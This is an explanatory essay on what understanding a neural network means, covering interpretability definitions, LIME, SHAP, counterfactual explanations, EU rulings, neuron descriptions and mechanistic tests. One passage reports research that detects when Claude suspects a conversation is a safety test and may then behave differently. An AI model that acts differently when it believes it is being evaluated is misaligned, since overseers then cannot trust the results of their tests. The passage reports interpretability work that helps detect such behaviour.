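# What counts as understanding a neural network

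## What do people mean when they ask to understand a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the layout of the arithmetic, but a training process sets most of the numbers in it, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. Such networks write text, recognise images, predict the shapes of proteins and score credit applications. Interpretability is research aimed at making trained networks understandable to people. It has roots in the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton examined what the units of small networks had come to represent, and it has grown quickly since about 2014. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that motivates the field, which is that people specify how these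 systems learn but not what they learn. Researchers still disagree about what would solve this problem.

### Why reading the numbers is not enough

An invented lender with a very small network shows what the numbers are. The network takes two inputs, an applicant's yearly income and existing debts, both in thousands of pounds, and computes three things:

- first unit = income − 2 × debts (or zero, if that is negative)
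- second unit = debts − 5 (or zero, if that is negative)
- score = first unit − second unit − 20

The lender grants the loan if the score is zero or more. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. The first unit comes to 10, the second to 5 and the score to −15, so the lender refuses. The constants in the formulas are the network's weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every applicant. The units' values for this applicant, 10 and 5, are activations.

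Anybody can follow this network and even name its parts. The first unit roughly represents spare income, and the second represents debt beyond a safe level. A large network does the same sort of arithmetic with billions of weights. Its owner can print out every weight and, for any input, every activation, which is far better access than neuroscientists have to a brain. But nobody assigned the units their roles, so there is no record of what any of the numbers are for.

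Roles and units may not match one to one, either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes single neurons (the units of a network) that seem to respond to several kinds of thing. It is also risky to guess a network's method from how a person would do the task. The paper gives the example of a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might do such sums with simple carries, but the network's method involved a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and researchers worked that out only in retrospect.

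What more a person needs, beyond the printout, depends on what they are trying to understand. There are at least four candidates, and the refused loan raises a different question about each:

- One output. Why did the network give this applicant a score below zero?
- The trained network. How does it treat applicants in general, including kinds of applicant that nobody has tried yet?
- The training process. Why did past loans yield these weights, and would next year's loans yield similar ones?
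- The world, studied through the network. Do the weights reveal anything true about who repays?

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. The applicant may learn exactly why the application was rejected without learning how the lender treats anyone else.

### Several aims under one word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed papers that called a model interpretable and found that few of them defined the term. He concluded that it was ill-defined, rather than that everyone shared an unwritten definition. The usual measures of a model only compare its predictions with the right answers, so he inferred that people who also want an interpretation must care about something those measures miss. For example, a lender can measure how often its network predicted repayment correctly without learning whether its refusals were fair.

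Lipton found five such concerns in the literature, and they are quite different from each other.

Trust is the vaguest of these goals. If it only means confidence that the model predicts well, then a good accuracy figure should be enough, and interpretation is unnecessary. It might instead mean feeling at ease with the model, or being willing to hand over control. For handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If a network errs only where a human loan officer would also have erred, relying on it adds no new mistakes.

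Some researchers want causality. They hope to draw hypotheses about the world from a model trained only to fit associations. Others want transferability, meaning that the model will still work when conditions change. Lipton's example, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. This was correct in the data because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. Credit scores have a milder version of this problem, since people can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them any better able to repay.

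The remaining two concerns are informativeness, where the model is meant to help a human decide (for example, by pointing to similar past cases), and fairness, where somebody needs to check a decision against ethical standards and contest it. Such aims could conflict. For example, if a lender published its model's weights, applicants could contest refusals more easily, but they could also game their scores more easily.

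Lipton then distinguished two ways a model might satisfy any of this. One is transparency, which means some grasp of how the model works, and it comes in three kinds.

Simulatability applies to the whole model and means that a person can take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The invented lender's network easily meets this standard. "Reasonable" is subjective, though Lipton thought that the limits of human cognition keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, may be enormous even when the path that any one applicant takes through it is short. Someone could then simulate each single decision without being able to hold the whole model in mind.

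Decomposability means that each part of the model, whether an input, a weight or a calculation, has an explanation that makes intuitive sense, as "income to spare" does. Lipton warned against taking such labels at face value. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, yet "effect of vaccination" seems an equally natural label in either case.

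Algorithmic transparency applies to training. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on new data. No such proof existed for deep networks when Lipton wrote.

These distinctions undercut the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but to match a deep network's accuracy they often need many elaborately prepared inputs, and then no one can simulate the model or say what each part means. A small network could also be more transparent than a long, unwieldy list of rules.

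The other route is explanation after the fact, which Lipton called post-hoc interpretation. It conveys something useful about a model without showing how it works. The lender might produce a written reason, a picture of which inputs the score was most sensitive to, or a set of similar past applicants. It might also fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network's outputs for cases close to this one. People explain themselves in much the same way. For all anyone knows, people decide by one process and explain their decisions by another, and human brains have none of the three kinds of transparency.

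Lipton worried that this route can reward persuasion. He described a system in which one model played a game and another learned to put its strategy into words by imitating human players' explanations. Nothing tied those words to the first model's computation. He warned that designers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may produce, deliberately or not, "misleading but plausible explanations". Admissions offices have done the same, citing "leadership" or "originality" as reasons that often disguised discrimination by race or sex. Researchers now call an explanation faithful when it matches what the network computes, whether or not it sounds convincing. A lender that tuned its refusal letters until applicants stopped complaining would have no reason to expect the explanations in them to be faithful.

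### Testing explanations on people

Lipton asked authors to settle on a definition and show that they met it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed ways to show this. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, so it depends partly on the human. They also thought that many systems do not need to be interpretable. A machine that sorts letters by postcode can go unexplained, because its mistakes do little harm or because people have come to trust it through long use. A system needs to be interpretable when the problem it is meant to solve is not fully specified, as when a bank wants a "fair" model for approving loans but cannot write down everything that fairness rules out.

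They ranked evaluations by how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real experts do the real task: a loan officer uses the explanations, and the researcher measures whether the officer catches more errors or discriminates less. Explanations written by humans for the same task serve as the baseline. Human-grounded evaluation also uses real people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a formal stand-in such as the number of inputs a model depends on. It is the cheapest, but it is valid only if one of the other kinds of evaluation has already shown that the stand-in tracks what people can follow.

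Two of their simplified tasks are important to the question of understanding. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and a new input and must predict the model's output. For the invented lender, an applicant who earns £40,000 and owes £4,000 scores 12, so the correct prediction is "granted", even if that applicant later defaults. The task measures how well the person knows the network, not whether the network is correct about the world. In counterfactual simulation, the person must say what change to the input would produce a different output.

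Neither task determines what kind of explanation to give. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about this, and surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His main finding was that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil, and they often don't say what the foil is.

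The refused applicant may be thinking of a neighbour who also earns £30,000 but owes only £5,000, and who got the loan with a score of exactly zero. In that case, the answer is debt. If the applicant is thinking of a colleague who owes the same £10,000 but earns £45,000, the answer is income. Both answers are true of the same refusal. *Explainable AI* (2017), a short paper that draws on the same survey, points out that this makes such questions easier to answer, because someone who knows how the two cases differ can answer without knowing most of the causes.

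Miller also found that people select one or two causes from a very long list, with predictable biases, and rarely want the full set. They find statistical generalisations unsatisfying without a cause, so "most people with your profile default" will not be enough for many applicants. They also treat explanation as part of a conversation, in which the explainer adapts what they say to what the listener already believes.

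All this describes what people look for in an explanation, and Lipton feared that designers would optimise for exactly that. Miller limited his claims to everyday explanations of particular events, and an explanation of that kind can be short, contrastive and also faithful. But researchers who want to know how a network works in general need more than a cause picked to suit one listener. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, treat explanations for non-specialists and explanations for theorists as separate goals, with the second requiring something like the full scientific method.

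### What a refused applicant can demand

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) suggested that lenders should tell applicants what would have changed the decision, without describing the network's insides. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. More generally, a counterfactual explanation gives the actual values of some variables and states how the score would have differed if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change in values is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues intended these explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change next time.

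As *Semantics and explanation* (2020) observes, counterfactuals match the form of explanation that Miller found people asking for. The main difficulty is defining the "smallest" change. The invented applicant could have got the loan with £15,000 more income or £5,000 less debt, and nothing about the network determines which change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues accept this and recommend offering several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change. A counterfactual also describes only the model. If the applicant raises their income by taking a new job, and the network has an input for years in the current job, they may still not get the loan.

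Meanwhile, lawyers were arguing over whether the applicant could demand any explanation at all. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman read this in 2016 as a "right to explanation", and both Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim repeated the phrase. Wachter and Mittelstadt, writing with Luciano Floridi, denied that any such legally binding right existed. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, among others, joined the dispute. Counterfactuals were partly a way to avoid this dispute, since a lender could provide them regardless of what the law turned out to require, and without exposing trade secrets.

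The EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has since ruled in favour of a right to an explanation. In 2023 it held that a credit score counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox recounts in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Its 2025 ruling concerned an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation that makes clear which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. Stating how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate. This is close to the counterfactual idea, but the court also asked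 for the procedure and principles "actually applied", which a counterfactual alone leaves out.

The practical effect of this is less certain. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complained in September that German civil courts were mostly continuing as before. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases against the credit bureau SCHUFA. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA won its appeals and that a lower court must hear the cases again. But where a score was decisive, the bureau must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other. It cannot refuse just by calling the method a secret.

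### The network as compiled software

A court can be satisfied with an account that one person can use to challenge one decision. Some researchers want far more. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares a trained network to compiled software. Programmers write source code with meaningful names in it, and a compiler turns that into machine instructions from which the names have gone. Reverse engineers work backwards from the instructions to a program that people can read. In Olah's comparison the weights correspond to the compiled program and the activations to the contents of its memory as it runs. The "Circuits" research programme, which he and colleagues set out in 2020, treated networks as features joined by understandable algorithms. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, and a circuit is a set of connected parts said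 to carry out one task.)

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: take the network apart, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, then test the hypotheses and go back if they fail. The same steps would work for an engine. Barez and colleagues now call the hope of complete understanding "ambitious" interpretability and contrast it with "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks. Some laboratories have moved towards the pragmatic kind.

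The comparison with software is limited because a reverse engineer can be right or wrong about the source code a program was compiled from, while a network never had source code. Williams and colleagues make a related objection to the search for a network's "true" features, which assumes that there is one natural way to divide the network up. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without insisting that one of these is the real level. Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

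Even the invented lender's network has two good descriptions, one in terms of its units and one as a single rule, and they are not interchangeable. The rule is that anyone who owes more than £5,000 gets the loan exactly when their income is at least £15,000 plus three times their debts. If an engineer deletes the second unit, the income that the refused applicant needs drops from £45,000 to £40,000, which someone could have predicted from the description in terms of units but not from the rule.

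Researchers who look for working parts in this way call their field mechanistic interpretability. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe showed in 2024 that people use "mechanistic" in competing senses. The technical senses concern the kind of explanation a researcher is after. The cultural senses refer to the community that formed around Olah's Circuits work and its successors at Anthropic, and may exclude similar research on language or vision models by people outside it. Williams and colleagues choose a broad sense that includes such research. Sharkey and colleagues choose a technical one, the study of the mechanisms that let a network generalise, or handle cases beyond its training examples. They contrast this with building models to be interpretable from the start and with asking why a model made one particular decision, which is the refused applicant's question.

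Sharkey and colleagues also define success in understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. These goals include monitoring systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying a network's internals to change what it does, predicting how it will behave in new situations and what abilities it will acquire, improving its training and design, and extracting knowledge that people do not yet have, for example about protein folding. Under this definition, someone could understand a network by being able either to predict its behaviour or to alter it reliably, without being able to do both.

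### Four candidate tests

Two tests follow more or less directly from that definition. Under the prediction test, people understand a network if they can say what it will do on inputs they have not seen. Forward simulation is the simplest version of this test. Under the control test, they understand it if they can change its behaviour as intended, for instance by making the lender's network ignore small debts without changing its other decisions.

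With a complete printout of the weights, a patient enough person or a second computer could pass the prediction test perfectly, but hardly anyone would call that understanding. One response is to test for compression, which requires an explanation to be much shorter than what it explains while losing little of what matters. Simulatability has a similar requirement, since a person can only step through a model that is small enough.

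The last candidate is explanatory quality. An explanation must meet the standards that scientists apply elsewhere, such as naming real causes, being simple and covering many cases with one account. Lipton's warning applies most strongly to this test, because people can easily mistake an explanation that satisfies them for one that meets those standards.

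## Is it enough to predict what the network does?

An exact copy of a network predicts everything the network does, but anyone who does not understand the original will not understand the copy either.

Someone with a copy of the network can change any detail of an application, run the copy and see the result the network would give, but they can't say beforehand what that result will be or which changes are worth trying. So a predictor that gives understanding has to let a person make the prediction, preferably for many cases at once. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. The approximation usually loses some accuracy, and people disagree about whether that loss is acceptable.

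### A simple model around one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which fits a surrogate to a model's outputs near one input. To explain how a model classified a message, LIME creates thousands of variants by deleting words at random and runs the original model on each. It then gives more weight to the variants closest to the real message and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few words. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

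L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for example by how many words it uses. L is the weighted error, summed over the variants z:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the input. A surrogate can therefore be badly wrong about distant cases at little cost.

The same idea applies to the invented lender. For applicants close to the one who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, both units are above zero, and a weighted sum fits the network exactly: score = income − 3 × debts − 15. Anyone can use it to predict the lender's decision on a similar applicant. But for someone who earns £25,000 and owes £3,000, the formula gives 1, which means a loan, while the network gives −1, which means a refusal.

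LIME can still provide information that a copy doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out messages right. Its decisions depended on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. Someone who learns this can predict that the classifier will do worse on messages from elsewhere. With only a copy, they would have to test it on such messages to find out.

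### Dividing a score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, borrows from game theory a formula for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are the inputs. Let n be the number of inputs, S a group of inputs that excludes input i, and f(S) the output when only the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. The share of input i, its Shapley value, is a sum over every such group:

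φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The second bracket is the difference that input i makes when it joins the group. The first bracket turns the sum into an average over all the orders in which the inputs could join. In practice, SHAP takes its baseline from typical data. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that assign one number to each input and add them up, only this one meets three conditions: the shares add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more.

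These conditions leave out a lot, even though they sound reasonable. Suppose two lenders consider only whether an applicant has a steady job and a clean repayment record, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first requires both (AND), and the second requires at least one (OR). An applicant has both, and the baseline is 0 for each input.

| When the job joins | Difference it makes under AND | Difference it makes under OR |
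|---|---|---|
| Before the record | 0 | 1 |
| After the record | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The repayment record also gets 1/2 from each lender, so both lenders would give this applicant the same explanation. If the applicant then loses the job, the first lender refuses the loan and the second still grants it. Nobody could predict that difference from the explanation.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is widespread. Their result covers SHAP and any other method whose shares add up to the output and that scores each input separately when the inputs don't interact. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, infinitely many pairs of models have the same explanation but respond quite differently to a change in the input. Without further assumptions, someone using the explanation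 to judge whether raising an input would raise the output may do no better than guessing at random. One team working on clinical trials had concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect, which doesn't follow in general.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and SHAP does work for linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found average-case failures on eight standard datasets. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives another simple case: if a model multiplies independent inputs that are centred on zero, SHAP gives every input an equal share of the credit, whatever its value. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times, so for a specific question about behaviour, running the copy is often better than relying on the explanation.

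### Is a partly false surrogate any use?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to any use of surrogates, at least for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. She argues that a surrogate must be wrong about the original in some cases, because if it matched perfectly, it would equal the original and people could use it instead. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and a defendant or loan applicant can't know whether theirs is one of them.

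Rudin adds that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replied that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate could therefore use race to reproduce the scores of a program that uses only age and criminal history.

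Rudin's alternative is to build models that people can follow from the start. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recounts, Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Her argument is strong for credit scores and bail, where the inputs are already meaningful quantities. It is weaker for images, where she accepts that deep networks have a large advantage, and for writing text, which no known short list of rules can do.

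The philosopher Will Fleisher answered this kind of objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He pointed out that scientists often understand things through models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but physicists still use it to understand why a heated gas expands. Fleisher argued that surrogates like LIME's are idealised models of the same kind, so they can give real understanding of the original model even though they work differently from it.

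This seems right as a reply to the claim that any error is fatal. But physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, at high pressures and low temperatures, while users of a surrogate often don't know when it fails. LIME can help a little, because it can show users how well the surrogate fits the variants it sampled. Fleisher's reply is weaker in the COMPAS case. People wanted to know whether the program used race, and an idealisation that is false on that point would not help them.

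Some explanations don't depend on what the network has learned. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classification. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods for making these maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed its ability to classify, and then drew the maps again. Some methods produced very different maps, as they should. Others, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that still looked much like the originals, because they mostly picked out edges in the image.

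Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that the problem extends beyond saliency maps. Sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, as a statistician would. By that standard, "each input contributed 1/2" is a poor explanation of the AND lender, since it fits the OR lender just as well.

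These arguments are all about understanding the network, but Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) asks when a network can help people understand the world. It concludes that a network's opacity is less of an obstacle than a lack of independent evidence linking the model to the thing it is about. Doctors already know a lot about how the look of a mole relates to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. A network said to detect sexual orientation from faces has no such evidence behind it. The pneumonia model that assigned a lower risk to asthmatic patients also fits Sullivan's view, because people could see what it did with asthma but needed to know about hospital treatment to interpret it.

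### Predicting activations from a description

People can also predict what happens inside a network. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this for neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. They showed a stronger model, GPT-4, passages of text with one neuron's activation on each word, and asked it to describe briefly what the neuron responds to. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and new passages, and had it guess the activations. They scored the description by the correlation between the guessed and real activations. The guesses had to be based on a description that a person can read, whereas a copy of the neuron would score perfectly without one.

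According to the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. A low score doesn't show whether the neuron has no simple meaning, the description missed its meaning, or GPT-4 guessed badly from a good description.

Jing Huang and colleagues re-examined these descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They first checked whether a neuron fired on all the text that fitted its description and on nothing else. Then they tested a harder kind of prediction, that changing the neuron's activation would change how the model handled the described concept. Even the highest-scoring descriptions made many errors on the first test, and on the second the neurons had little or no causal effect. A description such as "names of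 cities" might score well because it fits every passage where a neuron fired strongly, even though the neuron ignores most cities.

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had found a related problem in Google's language model BERT, which they described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They took several datasets and collected the sentences in each that activated a neuron most strongly. The sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but the theme could be different in another dataset. A researcher who used only one dataset would have written a confident description of the neuron, and new sentences from the same dataset would have confirmed it.

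### The dispute over readable neurons

After results like these, many researchers turned away from neurons. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, giving the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and tried to describe those features instead.

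In 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons do as well as sparse autoencoder features at accounting for a language model's computation with few parts. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had started the OpenAI project on describing neurons, made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes the older results to weak tools and to flaws in the design of early image models. He also warns that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as a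 single job.

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more directly about prediction. The researchers had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. A second model, given only a description, could distinguish text that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off, substituting activations guessed from its description undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. They could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

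This is much better than 1.7%, though the figures don't measure the same thing. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject, so a vague description might pass here but fail Huang and colleagues' test. The 73% and the newly written text are therefore more impressive.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used, and wants to see tests on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training and on patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. Bolukbasi and colleagues' result is a good reason to ask about the texts. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

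A second objection is the number of neurons involved. Tigges and colleagues found that silencing the weakest 92% of activations in the part of the model they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had an accurate description, nobody could combine 286,000 descriptions in their head to predict the next word.

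A neuron can also be described by what it adds to a model's output, rather than only by what makes it fire, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) do in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron helps produce the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is the Gospel writer. An automated description of when that neuron fires does not mention John. Neurons looked less like mixtures of unrelated concepts when judged by their contributions, since in the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a compromise in which superposition is real but occurs in the shared stream of activations that passes between layers, not in the neurons.

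### Descriptions that can be invented

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, take a different approach at Anthropic. They describe all the activations at one point in a model's processing together, and they train the describer instead of just prompting it. One language model turns the list of activations into a few short paragraphs. Another sees only the paragraphs and tries to rebuild the list. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, and the score is

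1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The paragraphs could score well without being true or even readable. The two models could in principle be using a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the paragraphs, shuffling them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

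However, the paragraphs contain invented claims. The description of one passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that doesn't appear in the passage. Such false claims were common, and they didn't become rarer as the score improved. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they came up at several neighbouring points in the text. Removing a true claim usually hurt the rebuilding more than removing a false one, but not always, so this can't reliably show whether an individual claim is true.

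A reader can catch these errors by looking at the passage. Claims about what a model suspects or plans are much harder to check, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the describer might infer things that the activations don't contain. Its early training may encourage this, because they first trained it on another model's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking" at a given point in a text. They say that they used a prompt that "leads the witness" to produce those guesses.

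They therefore tested whether the descriptions vary as they should. Anthropic wants to know when its model Claude suspects that a conversation is a safety test, because Claude may then behave differently. The descriptions mentioned being tested in 4% of ordinary coding conversations, and in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 actual tests. On seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often or about as often as before. This is decent evidence that the descriptions track something real, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as a measure of how strongly Claude suspects a test.

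In another case, the descriptions led to a prediction that people could check directly. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the first Russian word appeared. The researchers guessed that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. They searched the data and found such conversations.

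## Is it enough to control what the network does?

Finding those conversations confirmed a guess about Claude's training data, but it did not show that the activations described as Russian caused the Russian replies. The activations might have predicted the replies without causing them, as a barometer reading predicts a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* uses the barometer to show that predicting something is not the same as explaining it. Moving the barometer's needle does not change the weather. Researchers can run a similar check on a network by changing the activations and seeing whether the reply changes.

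### What counts as a working part

The new mechanists are philosophers who study how scientists, especially biologists, explain things by their parts. They define a mechanism as a set of parts whose organised activities are responsible for something, such as a worm backing away when someone touches its head. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies this approach to neural networks, where researchers alter the supposed parts one at a time to learn what each contributes.

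But many things inside a worm have nothing to do with its backing away. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test for picking out the relevant ones, called mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, state it as three conditions, which together are enough to show that X is a working part of what S does:

- X is part of S.
- Some change to what X does changes what S does.
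- Some change to what S does changes what X does.

Suppose the invented lender's network had a third unit that copied the applicant's debts but had no connection to the score. Its value would be high for many refused applicants, so it would help an observer predict refusals. But setting it to zero wouldn't change the score, so it would fail the second condition. The computer's power supply fails the third condition because it works the same way whoever applies, even though cutting the power stops the network. The network's real second unit passes, because setting it to zero raises the refused applicant's score from −15 to −10, and its value is higher for an applicant with bigger debts.

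Several philosophers objected that the third condition is incoherent, because a worm's backing away partly consists of its neurons firing and so can't also cause them to fire. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, call the criticism of the original test decisive. Craver and colleagues answer by describing the experiment differently. The experimenter taps the worm's head, which starts a chain of events that makes the worm move. They count a neuron as a working part if it lies on the causal path between the tap and the movement. They also require the experiments in the two directions to match, which roughly means that the change an experimenter makes directly to the neuron should be like the change a tap produces.

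This version suits neural networks well because their inputs and outputs are easy to identify. The matching requirement matters because a researcher can set activations to any value, including values that no input would produce.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that researchers should study large networks as biologists study organisms, and that this will let them both predict and control what networks do. Its main example is the work of Olah and colleagues on the image network InceptionV1. The team traced how neurons that respond to lines feed into later neurons that respond to curves. A team member then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the same plan, and it responded to images much as the original did. The original circuit has more than 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe how it works. Because the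 new weights were based on that description rather than copied, the detector's success is good evidence that the description is right.

### The dispute over attention

Many language models compute attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the next step. The weights add up to 1, but that doesn't necessarily make them a measure of each word's importance.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) changed a model's attention weights to test whether they explain its output. In one hostile film review, the model put much of its attention on the word "waste" and classified the review as negative. They substituted weights that gave more attention to other words, such as "was", without changing the rest of the network, and got nearly the same output. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was"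 couldn't both be responsible for the output, so highlighting the words with the most attention was misleading.

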